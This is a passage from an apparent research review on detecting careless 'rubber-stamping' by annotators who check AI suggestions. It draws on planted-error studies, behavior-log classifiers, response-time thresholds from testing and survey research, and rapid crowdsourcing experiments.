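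Most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a general readiness to reject was an advantage, and these results are not enough reason for projects to hire skeptics. If a skeptic rejected an extra 10 percent of all suggestions at random, accuracy would rise by 1.4 points on the seven tables but fall by 8 points with a model that is right 90 percent of the time. The skeptics may also have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to establish that.

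A suggestion's apparent source can also affect how people treat it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. They then measured the gap between the teacher's revised mark and a fair one. When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22 percent larger under the AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, so a test that planted only lenient scores would not have detected this effect.

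### Strong influence without faster work

Schroeder and colleagues relied on a comparison with blind labels for the same conversation excerpts instead of planting errors. The study had 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations according to its conference version, and 410 annotators according to another version. Each person worked under one condition and tagged about 20 excerpts, and five people tagged each excerpt.

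Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40 percent of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen. With the suggestions on the screen, a majority applied 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the interface presented them. By the measure for tasks without an agreed answer, (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), the suggestions removed 68 to 78 percent of the disagreement between the crowd and the model.

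Individual annotators' choices probably shifted less than the majority labels did, because majority votes magnify a shared tendency. If each of five people independently applies a suggested tag with a probability of 45 percent, a majority applies it about 41 percent of the time. Raising the individual probability to 70 percent raises the majority figure to 84 percent. In this simplified case, an individual's rate of disagreement with the suggestions falls from 55 to 30 percent, a reduction of 45 percent, yet the majority labels change about as much as they did in the experiment.

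The shift was not obvious in the time logs. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text took 24 seconds longer per excerpt than those who saw no suggestions, and 12 seconds longer on a second set of conversations, from Boston. Only the assisted groups had to rate the suggestions, but answering a question with three possible answers seems unlikely to have taken the whole 24 seconds.

The evidence is weaker for the group that saw the suggested tags highlighted in advance. These annotators took only 12 seconds longer than the blind ones, and the extra rating question could account for that. They were 12 seconds faster than the group that answered the same question but saw the suggestions as text. Highlighting may therefore have saved some effort, which a comparison with only the blind annotators would not show. It also produced the most unanimous agreement with the model.

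The comprehension checks are limited evidence that annotators still understood the basic task. Schroeder and colleagues took the steady failure rate as a sign of this, but they had chosen the checks from items on which nearly all of an earlier group had agreed. A language model probably gets such clear-cut items right too, in which case an annotator who copied its suggestions would pass the checks without reading anything.

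Suggestions do save time on other tasks. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, 18 people marked events in videos and worked a median of 35 percent faster with suggestions. This advantage grew as sessions went on. Dividing a video into segments by hand takes many small operations, which a good suggestion makes unnecessary. Annotators reported several cases where the suggestion was perfect and they only had to review and submit it, so a fast decision on this task may reflect a good suggestion. The advantage could have grown because annotators had more practice with the tool or because they checked suggestions less carefully, and times alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

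### Steady acceptance in a study of German tweets

An annotator who comes to trust a model too much should accept more of its suggestions over time. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked for such a rise in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. (This is Tilman Beck, not the Jacob Beck who led the study on emissions tables.) The researchers asked 21 social science students to sort tweets about measures against the pandemic into four categories: unrelated, comment, support and refute. Seven students saw no suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a fixed model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labeled. The last seven started with suggestions from the same model, but in the second round the software kept retraining it on each student's own labels.

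Acceptance hardly changed between the two rounds of 100 tweets. It went from 73 to 72 percent with the fixed model and from 68 to 69 percent with the updated one. The researchers concluded that the annotators remained critical.

A steady rate cannot support that conclusion. A student who accepted 73 percent of the suggestions at random in both rounds would produce the same figures, and so would one who checked half of the tweets throughout and accepted the rest unread. The test can detect growing trust, but not carelessness present from the start.

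Comparing the acceptance rate with the model's accuracy also doesn't show how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. The model was right on 68 percent of the 40 tweets held back for testing. At that accuracy, students who accepted 73 percent of suggestions must have accepted at least 16 percent of the wrong ones. But with so few test tweets, the 95 percent interval for the accuracy runs from about 52 to 80 percent. At 52 percent accuracy, the students must have accepted at least 44 percent of the wrong suggestions, while at 80 percent they could have accepted none.

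The study also included 60 control tweets with expert labels, 30 in each round. Such items can expose rubber-stamping only if some of the suggestions on them are wrong, and few were, because the tweets came from the data used to train the model. The suggestions matched the experts' labels 97 percent of the time in the fixed-model group and 94 percent in the other, so each student saw only two to four wrong ones. A student who accepted every suggestion from the fixed model would have scored 97 percent, well above that group's actual 91 percent.

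The overall acceptance rates may include these control tweets, which made up 30 of the 100 tweets in each round. If they do, a perfect annotator would accept about 77 percent of the fixed model's suggestions, slightly more than the students did.

The best evidence that students were vigilant is the kinds of suggestions they rejected. In the fixed-model group, they changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated", but seldom changed a suggestion of "unrelated" to anything else. One of the tweets misclassified as a comment was about Naomi Campbell traveling in a protective suit. It mentioned "protective measures" but had nothing to do with government policy. If students had rejected suggestions at random, they would have rejected about the same share in every category. As a group, the students were evidently reading many of the tweets, but the new tweets had no expert labels, so we don't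 know how many errors they missed.

The averages also hide individual differences. One student in the updated-model group spent less than a second per tweet on average and accepted almost everything, whereas all the others took at least seven seconds. The researchers removed this student's labels. Including them would have raised the group's average acceptance in the first round from 68 to about 73 percent, the same as in the other group, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem. In the second round, acceptance varied more between students in the updated-model group, even though the average stayed the same.

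### When the model's accuracy falls

A better test is to change the model's accuracy and see whether the acceptance rate changes with it. If *s* and *u* stay constant, each percentage point of accuracy lost should lower the acceptance rate by *s* − *u* points. The rate falls by a full point for a perfect annotator and stays the same for a rubber-stamper. A project that knows the accuracy in each period can therefore estimate *s* − *u* from acceptance rates alone.

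*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes close to this design. In it, 18 final-year medical students and 30 practicing physicians classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them at the start that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but set its advice to be right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, then on 60, 50 and 0 percent of the next three sets of ten.

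The paper doesn't report how often physicians accepted the AI's suggestions, but this can be calculated for the first and last blocks from the accuracy of their final diagnoses. In the last block, every suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a physician was wrong exactly when they agreed with the AI. Average accuracy was 58 percent, so they accepted 42 percent of the suggestions. In the first block, only one suggestion was wrong and physicians were right 81 percent of the time, so they must have accepted between 71 and 91 percent of the suggestions, depending on how many of them accepted the wrong one.

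Acceptance therefore fell by 30 to 50 points while the AI's accuracy fell by 90. If *s* and *u* were the same in both blocks, *s* was about 0.84 and *u* about 0.42, a difference of 0.42. The physicians were plainly not rubber-stamping as a group, but by this estimate their acceptance fell less than half as much as the AI's accuracy. The assumption of constant rates is rough. The last block also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as another hint that the system was broken, and this may have changed how people judged the system.

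Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which provides a baseline for judging whether the advice caused the mistakes. Their unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly over the trial, but from the second block on, average accuracy with the AI was lower than this baseline. The faulty advice therefore led some physicians to abandon correct answers. Answering first did not protect them, since in the last block this group accepted 48 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 35 percent in the group that saw the AI's advice from the start.

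*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared 22 physicians who received error-free advice from a language model with 22 whose advice included errors. The first group scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent. Neither group worked without advice, so the gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm done by wrong advice. A baseline without advice would separate these two effects.

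Most of the participants in the heart-sound trial did not realize that the AI was getting worse. Only six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Yet their pooled acceptance rate had dropped by at least 30 points. A team's falling acceptance rate can therefore reveal a failing model even if no annotator reports a problem.

### What a few items can say about one annotator

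All of these experiments are much more informative about groups than about individuals. In the emissions study, each annotator saw four wrong suggestions that counted toward the results. A person who accepted all four might be a rubber-stamper, but the 95 percent interval for their *u* still runs from 40 to 100 percent. The table shows how the interval shrinks as a person reviews more suggestions known to be wrong.

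| Known wrong suggestions per person | Range for *u* if the person accepts half | Range for *u* if the person accepts all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (German tweets, fixed model) | 1 to 99 percent | 16 to 100 percent |
| 4 (emissions tables) | 7 to 93 percent | 40 to 100 percent |
| 20 (heart sounds) | 27 to 73 percent | 83 to 100 percent |
| 100 | 40 to 60 percent | 96 to 100 percent |

Even a high *u* does not establish rubber-stamping, which requires that *s* and *u* be equal. In the emissions study, each annotator saw three right suggestions and four wrong ones. Someone who accepted three at random would pick exactly the right ones once in 35 tries, so a perfect record is just enough to rule out blind acceptance at the 5 percent level. If the annotator also accepted one wrong suggestion, the chance of doing as well blindly rises to 11 percent. Only a perfect record could therefore rule out blind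 acceptance, but the average annotator misjudged two of the seven suggestions.

In the study of conversation excerpts, no annotator worked both with and without suggestions, so the data cannot show how far any one person's annotations moved toward the model's.

Individual differences are still large enough to be worth measuring. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, when every suggestion was wrong, the standard deviation of physicians' accuracy was 25 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points on ten items, so the real differences between physicians had a standard deviation of about 20 points. In the first block, when one suggestion in ten was wrong, the standard deviation was 11 points, no more than chance would produce. Accuracy while the AI was mostly right therefore did little to distinguish the physicians who later resisted its errors from those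 who followed them.

With enough planted errors, a project can identify raters who accept unusually many of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed earlier annotations of mistakes in machine translations and could delete, change or keep each one. The researchers had added false annotations where no person had marked anything. The median rater kept 8.8 percent of the false annotations for Chinese-to-English translations and 13.5 percent for English-to-German, where one rater kept 78.8 percent. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since even with only ten planted errors, a rater with a true rate of 13.5 percent would keep eight or more about four times in a million.

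A rater who keeps false annotations may have skipped the checks or misunderstood what counts as a translation error, and the share kept can't be used to tell which. Comparing different kinds of error, as suggested earlier, could help distinguish the two but would require more planted items. Another approach is to get more information from each item, for example by training classifiers on detailed records of clicks, scrolling and pauses.

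## Studies that predict quality from detailed behavior logs

Two annotators can accept the same suggestion after the same number of seconds without having done the same work. In this invented example, both had to check the category that a model suggested for a long customer message:

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | accepted | accepted |
| Dwell time | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |
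| On-focus time | 14 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Scrolling | to the end of the message | none |
| Longest pause with the window active | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Changes of window focus | 0 | 2 |

Acceptance and dwell time are the same for both, but the other rows suggest that only A read the message. Researchers call such measurements features, and several teams have trained models to predict work quality from them.

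### From events to a prediction

Rzeszotarski and Kittur introduced this approach to crowd work in *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011). Their script recorded each click, keystroke, scroll, mouse movement and change of window focus in the worker's browser, and workers chose whether to upload the log. The researchers merged consecutive scrolls or mouse movements into single events so that workers couldn't fake activity by scrolling for a long time. They also added a marker for every 200 milliseconds of inactivity, which kept reading pauses in the record.

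Most of the features in these studies are counts and durations, such as the number of clicks, the number of pastes, the on-focus time and the delay before typing. Because counts don't capture the order of events, Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) also counted short sequences in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, for example a scroll, then any event, then a click.

To train a classifier, researchers need work whose quality they already know, usually from expert answers. Each piece of work becomes a row of features labeled "good" or "bad". A decision tree, one of the simplest classifiers, separates the two outcomes with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker clicked more than five times. The researchers then test the classifier on rows they left out of training. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the rows into ten parts and test on each part in turn after training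 on the other nine. A useful classifier must at least do better than always guessing the more common outcome.

These classifiers learn to predict bad work, whether it comes from carelessness or from lack of knowledge.

### Early success with a list of nouns

In Rzeszotarski and Kittur's first experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 40 words and ticked the nouns. The researchers obtained 185 usable submissions from 21 workers. A submission passed if it classified at least 80 percent of the words correctly, and 116 did, so always guessing "pass" would be right 63 percent of the time. A decision tree predicted whether a submission passed with 83.2 percent accuracy, using the number of clicks, the number of boxes the worker had used, and the difference between the time the platform reported and the time in the log.

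Some of this success comes from how the task was scored. An average list had 11 nouns, so a blank form scored 73 percent, and a worker had to tick at least three nouns to pass. The published statistics imply that the tree flagged roughly 40 submissions, nearly all of them real failures, and missed about 30 of the 69 failures. A rule that mainly flagged nearly blank forms would give a similar result.

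Rzeszotarski and Kittur recognized this problem and trained another tree without the click and checkbox counts. This tree used scrolling, mouse movement and the time gap, and it was right 78.3 percent of the time. By the same calculation, it flagged about 66 submissions, including about 19 of the 116 good ones. Even mouse movement partly reflects the answers, because someone who ticks more boxes has to move the mouse further.

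The same problem can arise on a review screen. An annotator who never opens the list of other categories has accepted every suggestion, so a classifier that uses list openings as a feature may just reproduce the acceptance rate and its ambiguities.

The logs were more clearly useful for measuring time. Mechanical Turk's recorded times were off by an average of 21 seconds, on a task that took an average of 73 seconds. The error was largest for a few tasks that workers had accepted and then left open.

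Prediction was less impressive on the other two tasks. When workers wrote tags for images, a decision tree identified clear cheating with 93 percent accuracy from the number of different characters typed and the total time, but only 17 of the 114 submissions were clear cheats, so always guessing "honest" would have been right 85 percent of the time. On a reading test, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.26, so the predictions explained about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

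### A larger test with web pages

Goyal and colleagues studied 3,984 tasks by 106 workers, who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. The models had to predict whether each judgment matched an expert's. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| Model | Workers may also appear in training | All workers new |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Decision tree on counts and times | 61.5 | 60.4 |
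| Random forest on counts and times | 67.4 | 67.9 |
| Random forest on short sequences | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Worker's record on earlier tasks | 69.6 | not applicable |
| Worker's record plus short sequences | 70.3 | not applicable |

The decision tree, which resembles the one from 2011, did worse than the constant guess. A random forest combines many trees trained on different samples of the data, which makes it less likely to learn accidental patterns. The best forest made 32 more correct predictions per thousand judgments than the constant guess.

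Several differences between the tasks may explain why behavior was so much less informative here. A worker rating a page chooses one of four options whatever the right answer is, so the number of clicks gives little information about the answer. A single judgment can also be right or wrong by luck, but luck partly averages out over 40 words. And a careful worker may disagree with the expert about a page's relevance.

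Reviewing a suggestion with an "accept" button is more like rating a page than ticking nouns, so the smaller gain is more realistic. Behavior data also added only 0.7 points for workers whose earlier accuracy was known, so detailed logs are most useful for new annotators, who have no record yet.

### Why the test needs new workers

A classifier can score well at predicting quality by recognizing individual annotators. Suppose a careless annotator uses a trackpad that produces many short scrolls. If eight of this person's nine submissions are in the training data, the classifier may learn to associate short scrolls with bad work, and it will probably be right about the ninth. But it may also flag a careful newcomer with the same kind of trackpad.

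Behavior logs can identify people even when they contain no names. *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence* (Heim, Seitel and colleagues, 2016) cites security research that identifies computer users by how they move the mouse.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur's noun experiment was especially vulnerable because its 21 workers made an average of nine submissions each and the researchers split the data by submission. When they added the worker's identity to a model that predicted exact scores, the correlation with the actual scores rose from 0.33 to 0.89. The worker's identity was far more informative than their behavior, so any feature that helped identify workers could have improved the result.

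In Goyal and colleagues' study, by contrast, the random forests did slightly better on new workers than on workers in the training data, so recognizing individual workers seems to have helped little there. It also cannot explain why the decision tree did so much worse than in 2011, since the tree scored only 61.5 percent even on workers in its training data.

Heim and colleagues got much better predictions, with no worker or image appearing in both the training and test data. Crowd workers outlined objects in photographs, and a model estimated how well each outline overlapped with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In cross-validation on 10,000 outlines of cars, the model explained 71 percent of the variation in quality. Its features included mouse speed, the number of corrections, and whether the outline followed the visible edges in the image. When they used only features of the image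 and the finished outline, the average error about doubled.

Behavior logs help predict quality on this outlining task because workers do most of the work with the mouse, and drawing a careless loop involves different movements from following the edge of a car. But checking a suggested label is mostly reading and thinking, so the log may show only a pause and a click.

Even in outlining, careful movements did not guarantee the right answer. About 2 percent of the outlines had an estimated overlap above 0.8 but a true overlap below 0.5. Some of these were accurate outlines of the wrong object.

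### Behavior around planted misinformation

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for behavior associated with accepting a machine's errors. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarize an article about sneezing and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false travel details, and to defend them if challenged.

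For the summary and the trip, the reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's answer. For the ranking, it was based on how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it. The researchers then searched the logs for patterns:

1. They cut each log into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new segment every second.
2. They described each action with 37 numbers and trained a neural network to compress each segment into a short code.
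3. A clustering algorithm grouped segments with similar codes, which produced 154 clusters.
4. They kept the 54 clusters whose reliance scores were similar in the training and test data.
5. In 18 of these, the scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. The researchers interpreted these clusters by examining typical segments and participants' descriptions of how they had worked.

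This led to five patterns:

| Behavior | High reliance | Low reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | one to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first (summary and trip) | not found | scrolled and paused on the task page near the start |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | went back to it for each item | read its answer, then ranked several items alone |
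| Editing (summary) | scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | made small changes in specific places |
| Hesitating (ranking) | paused, asked a follow-up question and still accepted the answer | not found |

Nine participants showed the hesitation pattern, in which they stopped for a while on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat. One question in this cluster was "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant reported arguing with the chatbot until it convinced them. A rule that flags short times would miss such people. They had questioned the answer, so they were not rubber-stamping, but the error still ended up in their work.

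The study is correlational because the researchers did not assign anyone to copy more or read less. Liu and colleagues point out that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behavior. The copying pattern also overlaps with the outcome, as the ticked boxes did in the noun experiment, because a person who pastes a false travel detail without editing it has already accepted the error.

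The clustering method is another reason for caution. Each one-minute segment received the participant's score for the whole task, so a cluster doesn't show that anyone accepted an error during those minutes. A 15-minute session yields more than 800 overlapping segments, so a few people can fill a cluster, and one high-reliance cluster contained only seven participants. If the significance tests treated the segments as independent, they overstated the evidence. The researchers consider their data insufficient for a predictive model.

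Logs can provide more direct evidence when people have to open the suggestion before they can copy it. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) grouped 547 paid forecasters by their sequences of actions. The forecasters could open a chart of the crowd's average forecast, and the log showed whether someone had viewed it before submitting the same numbers. The method needs no correct answers, so it can be used before the forecasted events happen. The main problem with copying the average is that the forecaster contributes no independent judgment, which is also the problem with a rubber-stamped label. The copied forecast may still be accurate.

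### Speed and fatigue in combining labels

Projects can also use behavior to weight each label, without accusing anyone of carelessness. In Goyal and colleagues' study, an ordinary majority vote matched the experts on 64.9 percent of the pages. Weighting each vote by its predicted chance of being correct raised this to 72.0 percent.

This gain is larger than one would expect from classifiers that barely beat a constant guess. One possible reason is that 656 of the 2,294 page-topic combinations had exactly two labels. If the two disagree, a majority vote is tied, and even a weak signal can help to choose between them. The 72.0 percent is the best result among several settings, and the same workers could appear in both training and testing, so a new project should probably expect less.

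More recent studies use simpler signals. In *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024) used time per task as a sign of speeding and the total number of tasks completed as a sign of fatigue. They added these to a model that predicts, among other things, whether a player of the board game Diplomacy expects to be deceived. The model beat standard ways of combining classifiers by 14 percent on held-out data and 12 percent on another dataset. The task times, recorded on Mechanical Turk, ranged from five seconds to almost three hours, so some probably include idle time. The gains show that such metadata can improve a model's predictions, but not that the fast or busy annotators were careless.

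*dopanim* (2024), a dataset of images of animals that are easily mistaken for each other, includes each annotator's average time and how consistently they labeled repeated images. Adding these and other annotator data, such as questionnaire answers, improved models trained on the labels. Consistency helps interpret speed because a fast annotator who gives the same answer twice may be skilled, though they could also be repeating a mistake.

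Projects can also act on fatigue before an annotator labels the next item. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that assigns items according to annotators' past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The system infers fatigue from workload, treating annotators as tired once they have labeled 50 items over two consecutive periods of the same day.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* that speed can be a poor guide to fatigue. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana without machine suggestions. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median time between labels also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under nine. But the students sped up most while agreement was stable,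 and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had leveled off. Weighting labels by speed would therefore have done little to correct for the decline.

The researchers also measured how often an annotator gave the same label several times in a row, as a possible sign of labeling without paying attention. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because putting the dataset's final labels in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6. On a review screen, the measure could miss rubber-stamping altogether, because someone who accepts every suggestion produces labels exactly as varied as the model's.

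The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the wider gaps in later batches to academic deadlines. The students could not see one another's labels in the tool, but near-perfect agreement within the same minute could also mean that they were sitting together and talking. In that case, labels that scored well on this measure would be less independent.

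### Using a model on another task

There is some evidence that behavior models can transfer between tasks. Rzeszotarski and Kittur trained a model on the reading test and applied it to the noun task, where its predictions correlated at 0.49 with the actual scores. Surprisingly, the model trained on the noun task itself reached only 0.33. Both figures are imprecise because the study had only 21 workers. If each worker counts as one observation, the 95 percent interval around 0.49 runs from about 0.08 to 0.76.

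Heim and colleagues report that their model needs no training on the kind of object it will assess. This is a narrower form of transfer than moving between review screens, because workers outline different kinds of objects with a mouse in much the same way. No study described here trained a model on one review screen with machine suggestions and tested it on another.

For most projects, on-focus time is therefore the first measure to add to acceptance rates and dwell times, and it needs no classifier. The next is a record of whether the annotator opened the material needed to judge a suggestion, such as a second page or a video. Never opening this material is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than an unusual mouse movement. A record that the annotator did open it is less conclusive as evidence of care, because the annotator may be "looking but not seeing".

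A full behavior model is worth building only if it predicts who accepts planted errors better than acceptance rate and on-focus time do. To test this fairly, the project would train the model on some annotators and evaluate it on others. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the screen changes. If a new layout shows the whole customer message at once, careful annotators no longer need to scroll, and a model trained on the old layout may flag them for not scrolling.

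## How short is too short: evidence from tests, surveys and fast labeling

A project that measures on-focus time still has to decide how short is too short. Researchers who run tests and surveys have studied this problem longest, because students and survey respondents often have little reason to try hard. These researchers look for answers given too fast for the person to have read the question.

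### Four ways to set a threshold

The simplest rule sets the same minimum time for every item. *Detecting and Deterring Insufficient Effort Responding to Surveys* (Huang, Curran and colleagues, 2011) studied careless answers among 725 undergraduates and is the usual source for a minimum of two seconds per item. A fixed minimum works for questionnaires whose items are all about a line long, but it makes little sense when one message has ten words and the next has 200.

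A second approach compares each response time with the typical time for that item. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2014), in *The Impact of Speeding on Data Quality*, flagged answers that were more than 30, 40 or 50 percent faster than the median for the same survey page. This adjusts for the item's length and difficulty, but if most annotators are rubber-stamping, the median will be too short.

Projects can also compute a minimum time from reading speed. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, multiplied the number of words in each question by 300 milliseconds, or 200 words a minute. They note that college students typically read faster, at about 200 milliseconds a word. The method needs no data from other annotators, but it assumes people have to read every word.

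A mixture model treats the recorded times as coming from two overlapping groups, one fast and one slower. It estimates the size, typical time and spread of each group, then calculates how likely it is that a given decision belongs to the fast one. The data determine the cutoff, but a model fitted with two groups will produce two even if nobody is careless, and the fast group may just be decisions about easy items.

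Suppose an annotator accepts the suggested category for a 60-word customer message after three seconds, and the median time for that message is 12 seconds. Suppose also that a mixture model puts a tenth of the decisions in a fast group with a median of two seconds and the rest in a group with a median of 13. (The logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups.)

| Rule | Cutoff for this message | Is 3 seconds too fast? |
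|---|---|---|
| Two seconds per item | 2 seconds | no |
| Mixture model, even odds | 3.8 seconds | yes |
| 50 percent faster than the median | 6 seconds | yes |
| 30 percent faster than the median | 8.4 seconds | yes |
| Reading at 240 words a minute | 15 seconds | yes |
| 300 milliseconds a word | 18 seconds | yes |

The mixture model gives an 85 percent probability that the three-second decision belongs to the fast group, compared with 11 percent for a five-second decision. Both reading-speed rules would flag more than half of all decisions on this message, including many by careful people who skim.

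### What a three-second acceptance shows

At 240 words a minute, a person reads 12 words in three seconds, and moving the mouse and clicking take up some of that time. The annotator therefore cannot have read the whole message at an ordinary pace while it was on the screen, but may still have read the part that mattered.

An annotator who knows the item type needs to read fewer words. If the electricity supplier's moving-house form always puts the request in the first line and follows it with 50 words of standard text, someone who has seen hundreds of these forms can confirm "moving house" at a glance. But they are assuming the rest is standard, so they will miss a note about a power cut that a customer has added at the end.

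A three-second acceptance is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when the words that decide the label come late in the message, or when each message is worded differently. A project can use its log to compare the time annotators spend on form messages and on free text. An annotator who takes three seconds over form messages but 14 over free text is probably using experience to judge the forms quickly, while one who takes three seconds over both probably isn't reading.

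### Rapid guessing on tests

Some students click through tests that don't affect their grades. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed *response-time effort*, the share of a test's items on which a student spent at least the threshold time. By the same calculation, an annotator who spent less than the threshold time on 60 of 500 items would score 0.88.

Tests have correct answers, so researchers can check whether a time threshold separates guesses from attempts. On questions with four options, random guesses are right 25 percent of the time. Researchers have generally found that answers given faster than their thresholds are right about that often, which is good evidence that students hadn't worked on those questions.

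This check must change for machine suggestions, because someone who accepts suggestions unread is as accurate as the model. The equivalent check is whether the annotator accepts wrong suggestions as often as right ones in decisions faster than the threshold (*u* = *s*). If *u* is well below *s* in those decisions, the threshold is too high or the annotator is good at skimming.

Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, point out that response-time effort is meant for multiple-choice items that people must answer before moving on. An annotation tool that lets people skip an item and return later doesn't meet this condition, because the final visit may be short even though the annotator read the item carefully the first time.

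Test researchers have also used the flag without excluding anyone. *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) introduced a scoring model that uses response time when estimating a student's ability, so that rapid guesses need not count as evidence of what the student knows. An annotation project could similarly treat a very fast acceptance as a missing vote. The project would keep the suggestion in the dataset without counting it as confirmed by a person, and could send the item to someone else.

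### Speeding in web surveys

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so survey researchers compare fast answers with other signs of low effort. Zhang and Conrad studied 5,523 members of a Dutch panel who each answered 54 questions about politics and values. On average, people answered 15 of the questions faster than 300 milliseconds a word. The researchers then looked for *straightlining*, or giving the same rating to every statement in a grid, which is the closest survey equivalent to accepting every suggestion.

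On each of the eight grids in the questionnaire, people who sped were more likely to straightline. The gap was especially large on a grid about foreigners, where 32 percent of the speeders straightlined, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. Some of its statements favored immigration and others opposed it, so identical ratings are hard to explain as a real opinion unless the person was neutral on every statement. On a grid about whether mothers should work, where identical answers are more plausible, 50 percent of the speeders and 27 percent of the others straightlined.

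Speed was therefore a sign of carelessness in this survey, but most people who sped through a grid did not straightline on it, and the study cannot show that rushing caused the straightlining. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* gives some experimental evidence on the effect of slowing people down. Across six experiments, a message asking fast respondents to take their time reduced later speeding and straightlining, and one subgroup answered simple arithmetic questions more accurately.

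Greszki and colleagues tested whether speeders distort a survey's findings. In a German election survey of 1,153 people, the median respondent took 33 minutes and the fastest took two. The 30, 40 and 50 percent rules flagged an average of 22, 15 and 8 percent of the answers on a page, respectively. Removing the flagged answers hardly changed the distribution of opinions or the factors that predicted them, either in this survey or in an American election survey.

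Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015) extended the test to nine online surveys in *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents*. Again, removing fast answers did not change the overall distributions. Coefficients in the explanatory models moved by about one standard error on average, and rarely by more than two. They concluded that speeding mainly adds random noise, if it has any effect.

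Rubber-stamping is more harmful than random noise because every error it leaves repeats a mistake the model made. The overall effect may still be small. If annotators rubber-stamp 8 percent of decisions and the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, rubber-stamping leaves errors in 0.8 percent of labels. But those errors will be concentrated in the categories the model confuses.

The two teams disagree somewhat about whether speeding is a personal habit. Zhang and Conrad found that 65 percent of the most frequent speeders in the first half of the questionnaire were also in the top quarter in the second half, compared with 25 percent by chance. Greszki and colleagues found that the same person's behavior varied considerably during a survey. Both findings can be true, since someone could be in the top quarter of the Dutch panel while answering more than half of the questions at an acceptable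 speed. This gives annotation projects a reason to recheck a person's fast decisions before discarding all of their work.

Thresholds also flag some groups more than others. In the German survey, the 50 percent rule flagged 12 percent of answers from the youngest respondents and 2 percent from those aged 60 and over. Comparing respondents with others their own age changed these figures to 8.6 and about 6 percent. Greszki and colleagues think the looser cutoffs remove valid answers from young and highly educated people who are simply quick. However, not all speeding by young respondents is harmless. Zhang and Conrad found no significant difference between age groups in how strongly speeding was associated with straightlining.

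A time limit also misses many bad respondents. Pew Research Center examined bogus answers in online polls with 62,639 respondents and defined speeding as finishing in under three minutes, when the median was seven. This rule flagged 1.5 percent of all respondents, but 87 percent of the bogus ones were not speeders. In the crowdsourced poll, bogus respondents took over three minutes longer than the others, and Pew suggests that many were working hard to give acceptable answers. Finding no fast annotators therefore doesn't show that a project's labels are sound, especially as time spent on the emissions tables was unrelated to accuracy.

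### Usable labels from very fast judgments

People can also produce good data at speeds that every rule above would flag. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers a stream of images for 100 milliseconds each. They asked workers to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog, and told them that they would inevitably miss some.

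By the time a worker pressed the key, several more images had passed. The researchers recovered the intended labels in three steps:

1. They measured the delay on items with known answers. In a calibration test with colored dots, workers reacted after an average of 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92.
2. They treated each keypress as evidence for several images at once, giving the most weight to those shown about 400 milliseconds earlier.
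3. They showed the images to each worker in a different random order and combined the evidence. A dog's neighbors in the stream changed from worker to worker, so only the dog itself collected support from most of them.

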